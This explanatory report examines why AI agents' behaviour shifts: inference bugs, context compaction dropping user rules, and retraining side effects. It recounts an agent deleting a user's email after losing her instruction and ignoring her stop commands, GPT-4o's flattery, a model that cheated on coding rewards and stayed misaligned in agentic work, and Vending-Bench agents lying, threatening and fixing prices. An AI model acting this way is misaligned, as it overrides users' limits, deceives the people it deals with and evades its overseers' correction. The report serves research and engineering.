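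A repair exposed the last fault. Anthropic's servers draw each token from the most probable candidates, which they found using a fast approximate method. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been masking a deeper fault in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected it on Opus 3, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

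The effects also depended on where a customer bought access. The last two faults did not affect other companies' cloud platforms, and on Amazon's platform the misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. So two companies using the same Sonnet 4 weights in the same week could reasonably disagree about whether the model had got worse.

Anthropic deployed its correction to the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. According to *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September and closed the case on 17 September. Its ordinary evaluations had missed the degradation, which Anthropic attributes partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. When complaints jumped on 29 August,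 nobody at first connected them to that day's routine traffic change. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems, where they can encounter the same routing errors as customers' requests.

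## What resets and summaries remove from a running task

An agent can also go wrong partway through a task because it can no longer see part of what happened earlier, even though its weights, settings and system prompt haven't changed. Harnesses shorten an agent's visible history in three main ways: they restart the agent with an empty history, clear old tool results or reasoning, or replace the history with a summary.

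### A full restart

A full restart, like a new session, discards the whole visible history. The project's files stay on disk, and some harnesses also have the old agent write a handoff document describing the state of the work and the next steps.

In an engineering post on harnesses for long-running applications, Anthropic explains why it used such restarts with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a tendency Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not solve the problem, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. Restarts did, but they required extra time and tokens and worked only if the handoff contained enough for the next agent to continue.

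If the harness restarted the invoicing agent after three hours, the edited helper file would still be there. The new agent could rerun the tests and find the same two failures. But it would have the rule about the ledger folder only if the handoff or the CLAUDE.md file contained it.

### Clearing old tool results and reasoning

A harness can also delete selected parts of the history. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output. For older calls, it keeps the tool's name and arguments but replaces the result with a placeholder. The invoicing agent could therefore still see that it had opened the currency file, but not what the file contained.

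The agent could open the file again, so this loss is usually easy to repair. A result that depended on an earlier state of the program is harder to recover. If the agent ran a test before editing the code, running it again gives a different result, and the agent would have to restore the old code to reproduce the first one. On PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce machine learning papers, clearing tool results produced scores close to those from ordinary summaries.

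Old reasoning is harder to replace because it often exists nowhere else. Suppose the invoicing agent considered changing how the database stores amounts, but rejected the idea because another program reads the same table. The code shows only the fix it chose. When Salle and colleagues removed all but the most recent reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not score lower. The test used only three papers, with two runs planned for each, so the size of GPT-5.4's drop is uncertain. A caching bug in Claude Code also removed old reasoning in spring 2026, as a later section explains.

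### How compaction works

Compaction follows a simple rule, which *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives as an equation. In it, z is the text the agent can see, a is its next action, o is the result of that action, and B is the budget, the most text the harness allows. C is whatever writes the summary, usually the model itself.

- If z + a + o fits within B, the agent's next context is z + a + o.
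- If z + a + o exceeds B, the agent's next context is C(z + a + o), a summary that fits within B.

After that, the summary is the only record of the earlier work that the agent can see. The next summary is based on it, so anything the first one leaves out will stay out unless the agent comes across it again. In practice, most harnesses also keep the system prompt, and some keep the last few exchanges or the original request word for word.

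The full history usually still exists in a log, so the harness could write a fresh summary from it at every step. But *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that condensing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI therefore build on the previous summary instead.

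The model also has to write the summary before anyone knows what the agent will need later. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this limits how short any summary can be. They compare the summary to a message between two people. The sender has read the history, and the receiver, who has not, must answer a question without writing back. The shortest summary that allows answers within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest such message, a length called one-way communication complexity.

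To test how close a real product comes to the limit, they also gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that every later question would ask whether a particular item was in the set. After compaction, the answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a data structure designed for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size. Agents seldom need to remember 15,000 arbitrary items, but one that has checked several hundred files for a bug has the same problem on a smaller scale.

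### What the agent can recover from files

How much a summary disrupts a task depends on where the progress is stored. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length and had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its size. The agent then continued with the original task text, the summary and as many actions as the successful run had left. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across summaries from twelve models, and 68.5% with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

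Compaction in real products probably does less damage than this. The coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens before compression, so the summaries were extremely short. The limit on actions was also strict, so an agent failed if it needed a few more steps than the earlier run. The difference between kinds of task is more informative. In the table, "files only" means the agent had the project's files as the earlier run left them, but no history or summary.

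| Point of compaction | Web research with a summary | Software repair with a summary | Software repair, files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

In web research, the evidence is mainly in the agent's history, so a later compaction can remove more of it. In software repair, the agent's edits are on disk, and a later compaction leaves less work to do. When an agent at the 75% point had to restart from the original files with the same number of actions, it finished only 15.6% of the repairs.

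The invoicing repair contains both kinds of information.

| From the first three hours | What happens to it after compaction |
|---|---|
| The edit to the shared helper file | It remains on disk, and the agent can inspect it with Git |
| The two failing tests | The agent can run them again |
| The contents of files the agent has read | The agent can read them again |
| The reason for rejecting another fix | It disappears unless the summary, a note or a code comment records it |
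| A ledger rule in the opening message | It disappears unless the summary repeats it or the harness keeps the message |
| A ledger rule in CLAUDE.md | The harness loads it again |

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that an agent can recover compacted messages only if the harness has stored them. But storing them may not be enough. Salle and colleagues tested a harness that saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on PaperBench with or without the file, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 with it. One likely reason is that an agent won't know to search the file for a rule if nothing in the summary hints at one.

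### Losing the place in the work

Losing history can make an agent do worse even when it can look up everything it lost. Min and colleagues tested this with AppWorld, a set of simulated applications in which the agent can repeat any earlier query. MiniMax-M3 both did the tasks and wrote the summaries. Deleting the oldest messages and summarising them both led to worse results than keeping the full history. Deletion worked at least as well as summarising at budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summarising was clearly better only at the tightest budget, below 4,000 tokens, where the agent completed 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with deletion.

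To see what went wrong, the team returned to 590 points where compaction had occurred and ran the agent onward from each, showing it the full recent messages in some runs and the updated summary in others. With the summary, the agent's first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail or be blocked. From the second action on, the agent also repeated more of its earlier queries. Min and colleagues think summaries weaken the influence of recent events, such as a tool failure, that should change what the agent does next.

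Summaries also made the agent worse at recognising that it had finished. Once the job was complete, an agent with a 2,000-token budget stopped in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary and in 66.6% when it had the full history. Commercial agents have budgets many times larger, so the effect may be much weaker in them. Still, someone who sees a commercial agent keep working on a finished job might conclude that an update had made it more persistent, when it had only failed to recognise that the job was done.

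Summaries can also turn a tentative idea into a settled fact. If a summary of the invoicing job recorded double rounding as the confirmed cause of the bug, the agent might stop looking for another cause. Among the failed runs that Chen and colleagues examined, this error appeared in 56.7% of those that ended too early and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. When a summary left out something important, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done.

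### Scores can stay level while rules disappear

Salle and colleagues tested whether such losses affect the results of long, realistic jobs. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the same harness, OpenCode, on PaperBench, ProgramBench and PostTrainBench. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, the agent has ten hours to improve a small language model by further training. Gemini rarely filled enough of its context to trigger compaction, so its results provide little evidence on this question.

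The team compared five strategies: the default, in which the model summarises its own work; the default plus clearing old tool results; removing old reasoning before the summary; saving the full history to a file; and having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary. No strategy beat the default by more than the margin of error. Haiku's summaries made no clear difference to Opus 4.6's score on PaperBench, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. A developer who tests a cheaper summariser on one model therefore cannot assume that it suits another.

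The timing of compaction also affected some models more than others. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, although GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lower threshold and two at the higher one. On PaperBench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 and above.

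The summaries preserved the rules much less reliably than the scores. ProgramBench's instructions prohibit copying the original program and using the internet, and require an original implementation. These rules appear only in the opening message, which the summary replaces. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked whether each summary still stated each rule, and its verdicts agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 110 summaries. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

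These averages don't fit a constant rate of loss. If every summary kept each rule with a probability of 2/3, independently of the others, then (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, of the rules would survive ten summaries, but about 36% did. Differences in durability between the rules don't seem to explain the gap, because in the runs where the team counted each rule separately, all three were missing from similar shares of the summaries (77% to 82%).

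Losses varied far more between models than between rules. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76 and those of Opus 4.6 only 0.51. A mixture of such different models can lose rules slowly overall. Suppose half of all runs keep each rule with a probability of 0.95 per summary, and the other half with a probability of 0.38. The average is still about two thirds, yet about 30% of the rules survive ten summaries, almost all of them in the first half of the runs. The real mixture is more complicated because Opus 4.6 compacted less often, so fewer of its runs would have reached a tenth summary. For the company, changing the model could greatly alter how long the ledger rule lasts, even if the harness stays the same.

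### Prohibitions disappear more often than requirements

ProgramBench gives all its instructions at the start, but real users add them as they go. Salle and colleagues therefore looked at 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents, and found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. Losses varied greatly by type of instruction.

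| Type of instruction | Example from the invoicing repair | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show the currency beside each total | 6.2% |
| Working instruction | Pause for review after each module | 35.9% |
| Limit on scope | Do not touch the ledger folder | 36.8% |

Working instructions and limits on scope were thus missing about six times as often as feature requirements. A second judge model put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19% but found the same broad pattern. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes the summary around what it needs to continue. The agent needs to know what to build, but it can continue without knowing what to leave alone. A requirement may also leave traces in the code, unlike a prohibition that the agent has obeyed.

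Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found far heavier losses under harsher conditions. They inserted constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and on average only 17% survived compaction. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were fairly small, and the average includes two mechanical methods that kept almost nothing. Many of the histories also combined separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat an early instruction as out of date. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the kind of history.

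The result also holds outside artificial histories. Wang and colleagues took 126 constraints from real bug reports, along with the agent runs that had handled those reports, and no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. The choice of summariser probably explains much of the gap between this figure and the 81% in SWE-chat, where Claude Code wrote the summaries.

Constraints were somewhat more likely to survive summarization when they came late in the history or when the user called them important. With one model and prompt, adding the words "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38%. Changing the harness worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any constraint into a separate list, and attach the list to every summary. The list held more than 90% of the constraints. In two-option questions about what to do next,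 the agent then chose the permitted option at least 93% of the time, up from about 54% with the summary alone.

### Whether agents break the rules they lose

Losing a rule from a summary does harm only if the agent would break it without the reminder. In ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues found that the agent broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the summary had lost the rule, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary had kept it. In the SWE-chat sessions, the agent violated 7 of the 24 lost constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%). Violations were more frequent for lost rules in both datasets, as expected, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

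Compaction also can't explain violations that come before it. Opus 4.6 broke a ProgramBench rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before the first compaction. For the two GPT models, most first violations came after a summary that left out the rule, but their summaries usually left it out whether or not a violation followed.

Wang and colleagues found a much clearer effect when the rule blocked the obvious next step. They gave an inbox to an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and asked it to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted no emails in 100 sessions. After compaction, the researchers sent a short message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

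The rule was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the rule remained (8%). The sessions combined 20 random starting points with five follow-up messages, so they were not 100 independent trials. When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the rule therefore seems to have caused many of the deletions, but the agent sometimes deleted emails even with the rule in view.

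The ledger rule is more like the inbox rule than like most of the ProgramBench cases. The agent could lose the rule early in the invoicing repair without consequence, but not once the forbidden edit had become the shortest way to finish.

### The OpenClaw email case

Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox experiment on a real incident. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to her email. She said she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the same procedure had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue said the agent lost her instruction at that point.

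The agent then began deleting email. Screenshots show Yue telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept issuing commands. She ran to the computer to end the process. Accounts differ on how much it deleted. Fortune reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) reported more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails and attributes the explanation to Yue.

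Compaction is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is Yue's own diagnosis. Before the incident, she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might have missed something and hadn't yet worked that part out. A leftover instruction to be proactive could have contributed to the incident, along with the loss of the other instruction during compaction.

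The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, since she sent those after the compaction. The harness may have held her messages until the model finished a series of commands, or the model may have given them too little weight. A better summary would help preserve the original instruction, but only a stop control outside the model would reliably have ended the deletions.

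According to TechBriefly, the agent later acknowledged that it had violated her instructions and wrote a new rule into its memory forbidding bulk changes to email without explicit approval. The rule no longer depended on a summary, as long as the harness loaded that memory whenever the agent worked.

### When the model or its tools change during a job

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, which keeps each session's log outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Because the log is separate, Anthropic can also replace the harness without disturbing it, so a job could in principle begin under one release and finish under another. The new version would then have to work from a history the old one produced.

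Suppose an update changes the invoicing agent's edit tool so that it takes the text to replace instead of a line number. The new tool description is in the context, but so are forty earlier calls in the old form. If the model copies one of them, the tool will probably return an error, and the agent can correct itself. A change that causes no error is more dangerous. If the "save" tool now also sends the change to the live invoicing system, using it is no longer harmless, but the history still contains forty examples from when it was.

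Research on goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions, suggests that models copy patterns from their history. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of the subject, replaced an agent's past messages and tool calls with random strings and then gave it a chance to follow its instructions again. The more nonsense the history contained, the further the agent drifted. The study concludes that agents drift because they imitate the visible history, and not simply because the instructions are far from the latest message.

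A newer model may therefore pick up its predecessor's habits. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reused the simulated stock-trading task from the earlier research. Recent models kept to their goal when they started from the beginning, but many drifted when they continued from the history of an agent that had already drifted. A model's general skill at ranking conflicting instructions was a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift. Both studies gave the agent a simple choice between two goals, and neither replaced a model in the middle of a real job, so the size of the risk in practice is unknown. Still, if the old model had begun making small edits in the ledger folder, switching to a better one might not stop them.

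A new model may also have to work from a summary that another model wrote. Haiku's summaries did not clearly harm Opus 4.6 but lowered the scores of both GPT models. Salle and colleagues suggest that Haiku and Opus may work well together because both come from Anthropic. *CompAct-Bench* offers some evidence against that idea. Its agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Codex, finished 20% of 25 office tasks with summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 56% with summaries from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

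A model change can also make parts of the harness unnecessary. Anthropic had designed its restarts to deal with Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish early. Opus 4.5 largely lacked that tendency, so the restarts became what Anthropic calls "dead weight". Its engineers removed them and relied on automatic compaction during one continuous session. A team that makes the same change loses the handoff document, and any rules repeated only in that document are kept only if the summary includes them.

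A restart can still be useful after a poor run. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors when their history already contained errors, so a fresh agent may do better than one that continues. A company that updates the model halfway through the invoicing repair could therefore start a new session. That would remove the bad examples from the history and keep the edited files, but someone would first have to write down the ledger rule and the reasons for rejecting other fixes.

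## How retraining can shift priorities and planning

A new session clears bad examples out of an agent's history, but if the developer has retrained the model, the agent also starts with different habits. The developer intended some of these changes, but others are side effects, because training can't change one behaviour without affecting any others.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and their relative weights shape the finished model.

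### One set of weights for every task

A model uses the same weights for every request, so training on one kind of request can change its answers to others. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in agents that learn Atari games and are far smaller than language models. These agents estimate the value of each possible move and choose the highest. In a typical agent, one training update changed the preferred move in about 10% of all game situations, although the update used only 32 remembered moves. The team asked more than 50 specialists how many updates a change of that size would take, and their median guess was 1,000.

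Much of this churn did not improve play. Late in training, when scores had levelled off, each update still changed the preferred move in about 5% of situations. Churn continued when the team held the training data fixed, but fell sharply when they replaced deep learning with a simple linear method. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as unexpected changes in the network's output for situations outside the current batch of training examples.

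The Atari result shows that a small training step can alter many choices that its examples never covered, but the 10% figure doesn't carry over to language models. The Atari agents always take the top-rated move, so a tiny change can reverse a choice between two nearly equal moves. Also, a released language model is the product of many updates, which the developer tests as a whole.

### Rewards, delays and shortcuts

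Changing the rewards can alter an agent's choices more directly. In a hypothetical example, a careful plan earns 10 points after 20 steps, and a shortcut earns 6 points after one step. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay, so a reward r that arrives after n steps is worth r × γ^n.

| Discount per step | Careful plan | Shortcut | Better choice |
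|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 10 × 0.98^20 = 6.68 | 6 × 0.98 = 5.88 | Careful plan |
| 0.95 | 10 × 0.95^20 = 3.58 | 6 × 0.95 = 5.70 | Shortcut |

The choice flips at a discount of about 0.973. Close to that value, a very small adjustment is enough to reverse it.

Changing the rewards can also reverse the choice, even if the discount stays at 0.98. If the shortcut earns 7 points instead of 6, its discounted value is 6.86, which is higher than the plan's. If the shortcut still earns 6, a penalty of 0.1 points per step, perhaps meant to discourage rambling, lowers the plan's value to about 5.05 but the shortcut's only to 5.78.

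In the invoicing repair, the careful plan is the longer route through permitted code, and the shortcut is the one-line edit in the ledger folder. The agent could make this forbidden edit because of a lower discount factor, which is a change in planning, or a higher reward for finishing quickly, which is a change in priorities. To find out which had changed, a tester would have to vary the length of the plan and the value of the shortcut separately. With a 15-step plan, for example, the agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would still take the shortcut, while the agent that earns 7 points for the shortcut would switch back to the plan.

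### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI changed the mix of rewards in an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. It rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to its fuller account of 2 May, the update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment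 that removed the changes one at a time.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the release process included no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users.

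OpenAI released the update because trial users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision. The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to please people would therefore tend to do well in the trial.

Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that users were complaining about excessive praise by the weekend, within days of the change. Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which suggests that the problem may have started before the April release, but OpenAI's two accounts cover only that release.

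OpenAI had also been monitoring early use, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

This was a change in priorities that appeared in ordinary conversations. A coding agent with the same tendency might accept a programmer's mistaken diagnosis of the invoicing bug instead of investigating for itself, but OpenAI reported no evidence about long tasks.

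### Narrow training with broad effects

OpenAI had set out to change GPT-4o's general personality, so a broad effect was not surprising. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found broad effects from much narrower training. They trained GPT-4o further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning) to write insecure code, and the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire for power in answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

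The misalignment rate depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to the review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), the same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational.

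Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, to subtract the effects of fine-tuning in general. Both copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and another model scored the completions. For an opening about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

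GPT-4o again became more misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both of their training runs, and three more did so in one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), however, found the effect in all four of its models on each of three sets of harmful examples. The results are compatible because the studies used different models and questions, and some training topics produce stronger effects than others.

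Findings also differ on whether larger models are more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found the consistent effect only in open models with more than 200 billion weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship with size, though it did not repeat its runs with different random starting points. Models with similar overall misalignment rates could behave quite differently, and all of them became less coherent. A disturbing answer from a fine-tuned model may therefore partly reflect this loss of coherence.

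Some apparent effects of retraining come from superficial features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once. The researchers later traced most of this rapid recovery to differences in response length. When they equalized the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Developers may often be able to avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one with no detectable misalignment. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, that copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task. But to know when to stop, a developer has to test for behaviour that the training was not meant to change. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy in April 2025.

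### Changes that reasoning hides

Reasoning can hide the effects of retraining. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that contained subtly harmful advice. He then asked the model unrelated questions that offered it more resources, access or influence than its task required, and counted how often it declined. The table shows how much lower that rate was than for a copy trained only on correct advice.

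| Harmful share of the training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

At 75%, the model would pass a test with reasoning on but behave very differently if someone switched reasoning off. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the shift. Kaplan used two small models and deliberately harmful data, so the figures do not predict the effect of a normal release. But they show how two changes can combine. A developer could retrain a model, see no problem in its tests, and expose the shift months later with a patch that shortens reasoning.

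Training on harmless data also weakened refusals. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training only on correct medical advice, and the rate for Qwen without reasoning fell by 31 points. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and had only 35 harmful requests to test, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain.

For coding agents, the most relevant experiment in Kaplan's review is by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). Their model learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding environments and then became misaligned in six evaluations, one of which tested for sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look aligned in chat, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. If a developer corrected the invoicing agent's model this way, the model could do well in chat and still behave badly in the repository.

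### One API name, two months apart

Fine-tuning experiments show what training can do, but not how often a provider's own updates have such effects. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from a commercial model in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. In October 2025, they tested ChatGPT-5 through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model. They compared their results with August results from SpiralBench, a project that tests how chatbots respond to delusional and conspiratorial talk. Both tests used the API name gpt-5-chat-latest.

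Each test used the same 14 opening messages, with another language model playing a trusting user for 20 turns. GPT-5 graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreement and referrals to outside help. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor. Human graders also read the October conversations and found more helpful than harmful behaviour, but only by about 2.6 to one.

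GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same between the two dates, so a difference in the test procedure is a less likely explanation. But 14 conversations are a small sample, and according to OpenAI's documentation, the API name points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. Kirgis and colleagues could not see whether OpenAI had changed the weights, the instructions or a safety filter. Their result is good evidence that the system's priorities changed while the API name stayed the same, but weaker evidence that retraining caused the change.

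### Successive models in a simulated business

Longer tasks allow a closer comparison with agents. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its history grows to many millions of tokens. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run rival businesses and can email each other.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails from 20 such simulations with 13 models. A classifier flagged 12.6% of them for false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. They varied much more between versions from the same developer (a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points) than between developers' averages (about 2 points). A company that trusts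 one version therefore has little reason to assume the next will behave similarly.

That contrast is less striking than it looks, because an average over several models varies less than a single model does. Even if developers made no difference, averages of four models would have a standard deviation of about 5 points here, half that of individual models. Some models also sent very few emails, in one case only 21. An agent's conduct also depended on how its rivals behaved. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high after a recent misaligned email from the same rival.

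Not every flagged email reveals a priority. About 65% of them contained false statements, which can result from poor record-keeping. The agents' reasoning was available in 218 cases and confirmed a misaligned intention in 33, though other such intentions may not have appeared in it. Misconduct also became less frequent over the simulated year, so the length of the task alone did not make these agents behave worse.

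Andon Labs' comparisons suggest that a change in conduct may not last from one model to the next. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 as better aligned than earlier models but worse at running the business. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it expected punishment, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote, much as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had done. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Andon Labs adds that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with other agents more overall.

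TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes and broke 11 pricing truces, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. Claude recognised at one point that price-fixing could be illegal, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

Newer models drift less from their goals on a different long task. All the agents in the 2025 *Technical Report* on goal drift showed some drift, but most of the newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* showed none when they started with a clean history. *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that this improvement has a downside, because an agent that loses track of its goals also cannot sustain a long deception.

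### Why the effect on planning is harder to isolate

The evidence that retraining changes priorities is stronger than the evidence for its separate effect on long-horizon planning. The two are hard to separate in Vending-Bench because an agent's earnings depend both on how well it plans its stock and prices and on whether it is willing to lie and collude. Opus 4.8 may have earned less because it planned worse, because it turned down profitable misconduct, or both. The models may differ in size and design as well as in training.

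Developers can train models to plan. *DCAS* (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on plans and their execution. In Claude Code, the trained model solved 55.8% of its tasks when it wrote its own plan, while the original model solved 42.8% without one. The trained model also did better than the original in a newer release of Claude Code and in harnesses it hadn't seen in training, so it had probably learned more than how to work in one harness. But the 13-point gain combines the effect of the training with the effect of having a plan, and a success rate doesn't measure how far ahead the model planned.

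Fine-tuning may have had an unintended effect in Kaplan's experiment. Before it, Qwen almost never used up its 8,000-token limit without answering. After training on correct medical advice, it did so at least once on 30% of the questions. Training on short answers about medicine had apparently changed how long the model reasoned about unrelated topics. Longer reasoning is not necessarily deeper planning, and these were single questions, but the same change in an agent could cause the cut-off responses that Qwen3.8-27B produced in OpenCode.

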